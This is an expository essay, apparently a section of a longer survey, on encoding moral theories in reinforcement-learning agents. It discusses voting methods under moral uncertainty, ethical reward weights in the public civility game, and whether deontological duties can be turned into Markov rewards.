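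The second method, *variance voting*, replaces tactical votes with the theories' actual scores, rescaled to have the same spread. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from the average. With equal credences and ten people in the trolley's path, using the spread of this decision alone, the calculation is:

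| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push the man** | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| **Divert towards two** | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | **0.49** |
| **Do nothing** | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Doubling either theory's scores would also double their standard deviation, so the rescaled scores would stay the same. But with only two options, rescaling each decision separately would always give +1 and −1, and the number of people in danger would again make no difference. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent meets. A trolley heading for ten people then counts for more than one heading for two people.

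The weakness of variance voting is that an option no theory favors can change the result. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley from ten people to one, and the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6. If we scale the scores by the spread of this decision alone, diverting wins by 1.2 to 0.8. Now add a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. The −300 widens the utilitarian spread so much that the difference between one victim and ten counts for little. The utilitarian case for diverting shrinks to 0.04 and the deontological case against it to 0.09, so the agent does nothing. In the gridworld, adding the button had the same effect in many cases, although the agent never pressed it.

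Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that with three or more options, no non-random system can meet all of these conditions:

- If every theory ranks one action above another, the agent doesn't choose the lower one.
- Adding an option doesn't change the choice between the existing ones.
- No single theory always decides.

Variance voting meets the first condition but not the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the second but not the first, though they have no proof. Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, avoids the theorem but creates a worse danger. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favoured pressing the doomsday button, an agent that drew a theory at every step would have a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps.

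The result can also depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote's strength is the square root of the budget spent on it. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions that agree about the case, each with a credence of 0.2, their combined vote is 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 and deontology wins. For this reason, Ecoffet and Lehman give every theory the same budget and multiply the votes by the credences afterwards.

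Voting one step at a time creates another problem, which philosophers tend to miss because they usually compare complete outcomes. In one gridworld, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian learner voted for the lie as if it would also control the next step, but then lost the vote on pushing. The agent therefore lied without pushing the man, which was worse than not lying by the deontological scores and no better by the utilitarian ones. The solution was to make each learner predict what the agent would actually do next, given all the votes.

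### A fixed order and the public civility game

Ranking theories in a fixed order of priority requires no exchange rate between them, because the second theory only breaks ties left by the first. MoralityGym's weights approximate such an order for norms. The method works badly with consequentialism first, because expected totals are rarely equal, and the healer would break a promise to save an expected hundredth of a life. It works better with deontology first, because a list of prohibitions often leaves several permissible actions, and consequentialism can then decide among them.

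A designer can also rank ethics as a whole above the agent's own goal. In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) did this in the public civility game, the rubbish game that the 2024 review classified under two theories. Two agents cross a small grid to reach their destinations, and rubbish may block the way. An agent can shove the rubbish aside immediately, even if the rubbish hits the other agent, wait until nobody is near, or push it to a bin.

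Without moral rewards, each agent's average payoff is 5.30 if both use the bin and 5.45 if neither cares whom it hits. If only one uses the bin, it gets 4.37 and the other gets 6.38. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents do slightly better when both behave badly, so they have no shared interest in being civil. With only these payoffs, agents got hurt in 63% of episodes. A penalty of 10 for hitting someone ended the violence, but only 45% of the rubbish reached a bin. Adding a reward of 10 for using the bin raised that to 100%.

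Those tens were larger than necessary. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, by the same team, shows how to calculate a sufficient weight. In multi-objective learning, the program keeps a separate total for each objective until the designer decides how to combine them. Here only one agent learns. It gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step, as well as the same moral penalty and reward. The combined reward is

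own reward + w × (penalties + praise)

where w is the *ethical weight*. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the candidates.** The program finds every policy that is best for at least one value of w. In this game there are three.
2. **Pick the ethical one.** This is the policy with the fewest penalties and the most praise.
3. **Calculate the weight.** The program finds the value of w above which the ethical policy beats all the others.

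| Policy | Own reward | Penalties | Praise | Combined | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Throw the rubbish at the other agent** | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w | Below 0.24 |
| **Push it aside without hitting anyone** | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| **Take it to the bin** | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | Above 0.7 |

The last threshold, w = 0.7, comes from solving 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27. With w set to 0.71, the agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023) extends the approach to several learners.

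Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists if one policy achieves both the fewest penalties and the most praise possible. The healer's choice doesn't meet this condition if breaking a promise brings a penalty and each life saved earns praise, because A has no penalty but B earns the most praise. The guarantee therefore covers conflicts between ethics and the agent's own goal, but not conflicts within ethics, which divide the theories.

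The researchers keep penalties and praise separate when they define an ethical policy, so that an agent can't make up for violations with good deeds. But the final reward adds the two together with equal weight, which is safe only because of the condition about a single best policy. Without that condition, an agent could throw one bag of rubbish at a passer-by to have time to bin three more. Players of *Fallout 3* can similarly make up for murder by giving away bottles of water.

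The guarantee also assumes that the designer has chosen the right moral rewards and that the agent finds the best policy. The weight, like the merchant's penalties, is specific to the environment. If a longer walk to the bin reduced the agent's own reward by 1, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to about 1.12, and an agent trained with a weight of 0.71 would leave the rubbish at the side of the road.

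### Bounded Morality and the choice of theory by context

A selector doesn't combine verdicts at all but uses a different theory in different situations. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues give a reason for doing this. For a program with limited computation, the best balance between tracking more people and looking further ahead depends on the problem, so they treat each ethical theory as a strategy that is efficient for certain problems:

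| Theory | People and relationships tracked | Steps ahead | How it chooses | Suitable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act utilitarianism** | Many | Moderate | Highest total welfare | Large groups whose members affect each other little |
| **Deontology** | Moderate | Moderate | Rules out forbidden actions, then compares the rest | Clear rules and limited scope |
| **Contractualism** (an act must be justifiable to each person) | Few | Many | Best result for the worst-off person | A few people with serious objections |
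| **Virtue ethics** | Very few | None | Learned habits | Decisions with no time to think |
| **Care ethics** (close relationships matter most) | The people nearby | Moderate | Best result for relationships | People who depend heavily on each other |

An *allocation rule* sets whom an agent tracks and how far ahead it looks, based on the situation and the available computation. The healer might rely on habit when a patient collapses at the door, and on a utilitarian calculation when ordering next year's medicine. Kanwal and colleagues measure a strategy by its *regret*, the welfare lost compared with what an agent with unlimited computation would achieve. In their social network example, looking only two steps ahead led to a regret of about 0.32.

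This gives the selector a clear standard, but in the formal definition the rule receives the true state of the world as an input. A real program would have to work out what kind of problem it faced before analysing it, and could mistake a case that needs careful thought for one that habit can handle.

Kanwal and colleagues call their descriptions of the theories caricatures and say they aren't arguing for any particular theory or set of values. But they calculate regret against total welfare, discounted over time, and their formula for act utilitarianism is the same sum, cut off at the program's horizon. Their method therefore treats utilitarianism as the correct answer and the other theories as ways to approximate it with less computation.

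A utilitarian could accept this easily, since it restates the old distinction between what makes an act right and how to decide what to do. A deontologist could accept that rules save computation, but not that this is why people must follow them. If the promise to Ana were only a shortcut, a healer with a fast enough computer could ignore it whenever the full calculation favoured the strangers. The designer could add the broken promise to the welfare function, which has terms for relationships as well as individuals, but breaking it would then be just one more bad outcome to minimise.

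Contractualists have a similar complaint. In the healer's choice, B has the highest total and C has the best result for the worst-off person. Kanwal and colleagues would record the difference as a regret of 0.2 of a life, but the full calculation takes only a few lines, so a contractualist who chooses C isn't doing so for lack of computation. Virtue ethicists would object most to the column for steps ahead, because practical wisdom includes deliberation. They could add that a generous person doesn't value generosity for the time it saves.

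The proposal is more convincing for disputes that more computation could settle, such as one about sanctions between people who look different distances ahead. Kanwal and colleagues accept that other disagreements are about what counts as welfare. The dispute between Foot and Anscombe doesn't seem to be of either kind. Both considered the same six patients and the same drug, and neither had a difficult forecast to make. Anscombe asked whom the doctor would wrong by saving the one patient instead of the other five, and a longer calculation of everyone's welfare wouldn't have answered her question.

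## Whether every ethical theory can be turned into a score

The doctor couldn't learn whom a choice would wrong from a longer calculation of everyone's welfare, but a designer could include the wrong itself in each outcome's score. If breaking the promise to Ana lowers the score enough, a program that always picks the highest-scoring outcome will keep the promise. Some philosophers think this method works for every plausible moral theory. If they are right, a program that ranks outcomes could give the same verdicts as any of those theories.

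### Building duties into outcomes

To *consequentialise* a theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are always the ones with the highest-ranked outcomes. The philosopher James Dreier gave a method for this in 1993, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. The method counts the features of an act that matter in the theory as consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding a broken promise ranks above every other good.

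According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an outcome in this sense includes everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, such as the fact that the agent broke a promise, and not only what the act causes. Douglas Portmore describes a mechanical version of the recipe, the *Footian procedure*, which ranks the outcome of each permissible act above the outcomes of all the impermissible alternatives. For a deontologist who thinks the healer must treat Ana, the procedure ranks A above B and C.

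A single ranking of outcomes for everyone isn't enough for most deontologists, because it would require Abe to break his promise if that stopped Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Consequentialisers therefore usually give each agent a separate ranking, and Abe's puts his own broken promise below two broken by others. A reward can make the same distinction, as in the deontological agent built by Tennant and colleagues, which loses points for its own betrayals but not for anyone else's.

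Portmore and others want to keep what they find compelling about consequentialism while avoiding utilitarian verdicts. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* describes the compelling idea as telling agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about, then directing them to the highest. Dreier concludes that consequentialist and deontological theories differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar's motive is closest to a programmer's, because he consequentialises his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out its verdicts when the facts are uncertain. He doesn't believe that outcomes explain those verdicts.

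### What Brown's reply depends on

Brown argues that some theories resist this treatment. He defines consequentialism as choosing by exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, where "complete" means that of any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. He then proves that a theory fits the definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same set of possible worlds, the same choices are right for both.
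- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right in any choice that includes the first.

Abe's duty to keep his own promise violates the first condition, and MoralityGym's entry for *Sophie's Choice*, "No morally acceptable choice", violates the second. Brown's example of a theory that violates the third is a *satisficing* theory, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available welfare. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of welfare, the minimum is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80, so the option worth 80 is now right too.

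The proof depends on the definition, and consequentialisers can reject parts of that definition. If each agent may have a separate ranking, agent neutrality no longer follows. Brown replies that such a ranking could never be the only one that fits the theory, because how Abe's outcomes compare with Bert's makes no difference to what either should do. There would then be no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. That is a fair objection to a claim about the good, but it needn't worry a programmer, who only needs a ranking that works, even if others would work too.

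Moral dilemmas are harder to accommodate. Dreier dismisses as implausible any theory that allows them. Others suggest a ranking that runs in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another. No program could store that ranking as a score, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

Brown thinks the limits are good news for consequentialism. If it could agree with every possible moral view, it would have no content.

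### The all-or-nothing case

A case by the philosopher Joe Horton shows that ordinary moral opinion may violate dominance. Suppose a bystander can save a child from death only by losing both arms. Most people would say that the bystander may make the sacrifice or decline it. Now suppose the bystander could save either one child or two by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing still seems permissible, since helping would again mean losing both arms, but saving only one child now seems wrong, because the second would die for no reason.

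| Options | Permissible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, save one | Both | – |
| Do nothing, save one, save both | Do nothing, save both | Save one |

No single ranking of the options fits both rows. In the first row, doing nothing and saving one are both permissible, so they must rank equally. In the second row, doing nothing is permissible, so no option ranks above it, but saving one is impermissible, so some option must rank above it. Doing nothing therefore ranks above saving one, which contradicts the first row.

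The consequentialiser can reply that the outcomes differ. In the first choice, the bystander saves the only child who could be saved. In the second, the bystander saves one child and needlessly leaves another to die. The consequentialiser can therefore rank the first outcome equal to doing nothing and the second as worse.

However, if an outcome includes the full list of options, no outcome ever occurs in two different choices. Any set of verdicts will then fit some ranking, even verdicts that reverse whenever the bystander has the irrelevant option of whistling, and we can't use the verdicts in one choice to predict those in another. The program also has to store more values. Three acts can form seven different sets of options, and each act belongs to four of them, so the program needs 12 values instead of 3. With ten acts, it needs 5,120 instead of 10. A designer can reduce this number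 by recording only whether the agent could have saved more people without any further sacrifice. That is sensible, but the designer must already know that this fact matters morally and the option to whistle doesn't.

Using two rankings is simpler. The encyclopedia describes *Schefflerian utilitarianism*, which its defenders developed to explain why people may sometimes favour themselves and sometimes sacrifice themselves. An act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on both the welfare of everyone but the agent and total welfare with the agent's own share multiplied by ten. Suppose each child's life is worth 100 and the bystander's arms are worth 30.

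| Option | Welfare of others | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Save one** | 100 | 100 − 300 = −200 |
| **Save both** | 200 | 200 − 300 = −100 |

If the bystander can save only one child, each option scores higher than the other on one of the two scores, so both are permissible. When saving both becomes possible, it beats saving one on both scores, so saving one becomes wrong. Doing nothing still has the highest adjusted total and remains permissible. If the bystander would lose only 5 by attempting a rescue, doing nothing would score lower than either rescue on both scores and would be wrong, which also seems right. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, but by using two scores instead of one, the theory gives Horton's verdicts without making the list of options part of the outcome.

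Horton worried that if saving only one is wrong and doing nothing isn't, a bystander who won't save both apparently ought to save neither, which is hard to believe. *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* argues that saving one can be *conditionally* permissible, given that the bystander won't save both. A program could represent this by removing the option the agent won't take and comparing the others again. With the two scores above, saving one would then be permissible.

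### Judging two applicants by the same standard

A philosopher can put anything into an outcome, but the usual reward in reinforcement learning is *Markov*, which means that it depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. One of their definitions of a task is a list of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if every policy on the list scores higher than every policy off it. They proved that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain lists.

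A duty of equal treatment shows why. An official judging two applicants in turn may use either a strict or a lenient standard, but must use the same one for both. Let s₁ and s₂ be the rewards for judging the first and second applicants strictly, and l₁ and l₂ the rewards for judging them leniently.

| First applicant | Second applicant | Acceptable? | Total reward | If strict earns 1 and lenient 0 |
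|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Yes | s₁ + s₂ | 2 |
| Lenient | Lenient | Yes | l₁ + l₂ | 0 |
| Strict | Lenient | No | s₁ + l₂ | 1 |
| Lenient | Strict | No | l₁ + s₂ | 1 |

The two consistent policies together score s₁ + s₂ + l₁ + l₂, and so do the two inconsistent ones. No choice of rewards can make both consistent policies beat both inconsistent ones, because their total would then have to be larger. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks s₂ and l₂ by the same factor in every row. The designer can make the official always strict, as in the last column, but then consistent leniency scores worse than unequal treatment.

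The problem goes away if the state records which standard the official used for the first applicant. "Second applicant, after a strict decision" and "second applicant, after a lenient decision" are then different states, so the reward can be 1 for repeating the earlier standard and 0 for changing it. Both consistent policies score 1 and both inconsistent ones score 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues, reports that including more information in the state can resolve such counterexamples.

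Here the state needs to record only one fact about the past, however many applicants follow. A duty that depended on the whole sequence of 20 such decisions could require the state to distinguish 2²⁰ histories, more than a million. The designer also has to know before training which facts about the past will matter.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any list of policies that don't involve chance, some set of rewards can pick out that list. Two rewards are enough for the official. The first reward gives 1 for judging the first applicant strictly and −1 for judging the second applicant strictly, and the second reward reverses the signs. If the official must score at least 0 on each reward, both consistent policies pass because they score 0 on both, and each inconsistent policy fails because it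 scores −1 on one. But an official who tosses a coin for each applicant also averages 0 on both rewards, despite treating the two applicants differently half the time.

Duties that leave people some discretion, such as Kant's imperfect duty to help others some of the time, are also hard to express as rewards. Suppose an agent must help at least one of two people, so it may help the first, the second or both. A reward of 1 for each act of help makes all three policies better than helping nobody, but it also makes helping both the best, so a well-trained agent will always help both. To make the three equally good, the designer would have to give helping and refusing the same reward each time, and then helping nobody would be just as good. Abel and colleagues prove that such rewards sometimes can't separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones when all the acceptable policies have to be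 equally good.

In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so every reward gives them the same score. An official who would take a bribe and one who would refuse get the same score if nobody ever offers them one, although the difference matters to anyone who cares about character.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and ran it on random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, it found no suitable reward for some of the lists. It failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

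A duty to take turns makes alternating right and repeating wrong, the reverse of equal treatment. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards can't express this ordering either. Temporal logic, which describes whole sequences of events, can express it. But when neither the policies nor the environment involves chance, temporal logic only sorts policies into two groups, so it can't rank three from best to worst.

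### Objectives that no single reward captures

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply a stricter test, in which a reward must put all policies in the right order. They chose it because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters too. A reward that only has to make one particular policy the best always exists, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same state. This is why Neufeld and colleagues could calculate finite penalties that made a merchant follow a ranking of duties in one environment, even though no finite penalties can order every policy as the ranking does.

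Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several objectives and a rule for combining them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes a lexicographic order, a rule that maximises the lowest score, and a rule that maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold.

A designer who cares most about the lowest score, that of the worst-off person, ranks the healer's coin toss between A and B above both options. But the coin toss's expected reward is the average of the rewards for A and B, which can't be higher than both, so no reward can reproduce this ranking.

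A similar problem arises for an agent that should avoid risk. It might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5 points. Whether it should take the gamble can depend on how much it has already gained, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account.

Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state from which the agent can't return. But no ordinary reward represents the instruction in every environment, because those states differ between environments. Similarly, in Horton's case, a designer who knows the town can penalise saving one child wherever the agent could have saved two, but would have to list those situations again for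 the next town.

Absolute prohibitions conflict with *continuity*, a standard assumption behind expected utility. Suppose saving five people honestly is better than saving one honestly, which in turn is better than breaking a promise. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of these is as good as the middle one. An absolutist disagrees, because any chance of breaking the promise, however small, makes the gamble worse than saving one person honestly. One possible solution is an infinite penalty, and *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* roughly describes a ban on lying this way, as infinite disvalue for one's own lies. But a program that used this penalty couldn't rank a 99% risk of lying as worse than a 1% risk, because both would have an expected score of minus infinity.

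*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) represents an infinitely bad outcome with a reward made of two numbers. If exactly one kind of outcome is infinitely bad and ordinary preferences satisfy continuity, the agent can choose by comparing the probability of avoiding that outcome and, when those probabilities are equal, the expected reward. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a large reward when another route is safer, but takes it when both routes are equally safe. Such an agent can distinguish a 1% risk from a 99% risk, but it would also give up any benefit for the smallest gain in safety.

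Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward function gets its meaning from how it ranks policies, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. The paper lists ways to state a goal that can express more than Markov rewards can, including constraints, lexicographic orders, satisficing and reward-producing programs. Markov rewards remain the standard partly because they allow efficient planning and learning, but a designer who chooses one for that reason also limits which moral theories the agent can represent.

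### Matching verdicts and representing reasons

Suppose a designer overcomes all these limits and finds a score that matches a deontologist's verdicts in every case. That would satisfy Brown's definition, which doesn't require that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. Matching verdicts also doesn't favour consequentialism in particular. The encyclopedia points out that we could "Kantianise" utilitarianism in the same way, by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it produces the most pleasure.

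The Footian procedure may also be circular. It gives the highest rank to the outcomes of acts that the theory permits, then identifies the permissible acts by their top-ranked outcomes. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes the same circularity in deriving a utility from what is already "best" and then using that utility to find what is best. Such a score can still be useful for training an agent, but a designer who was unsure what the healer ought to do couldn't use it to find out.

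W. D. Ross made a related objection in 1939. He argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness. Defenders of Portmore's kind of consequentialism hold that the badness does explain the wrongness, because reasons to act come from reasons to prefer one outcome to another.

Christopher Howard objects that consequentialising gives the wrong kind of reason. If someone refuses to kill one person to stop the mafia from killing five, the explanation should be the value of the one person, not the agent's preference not to be the one who kills. The consequentialiser can answer that this preference comes from the respect the agent owes that person. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it means that respect explains the refusal and the ranking only reflects that respect.

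Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, bring the distinction to reinforcement learning. They separate *overall* judgments, such as "this is the right act", from the *contributory* reasons behind them. Suppose someone can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to meet the friend, and it explains why the rescuer should apologise afterwards. A single reward adds the two considerations together, and the total doesn't show that anything counted against the chosen act. The agent could justify its choice only by reporting that it maximised the reward.

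Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer designs with a separate reward for each value, as in later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. These designs leave room for different kinds of reason, but ranking the values in a fixed order gives each the same relative importance in every situation, when that importance can vary. A child's life matters more than a promise to have dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

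Even a program that reports its reasons may not show which theory it represents. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, "people are dying" can explain why a donation is right, but a moral theory is needed to explain why that fact is a reason, and a utilitarian and a Kantian will explain it differently. If a healer program prints "because I promised Ana", Kant and a rule consequentialist could both accept that reason.
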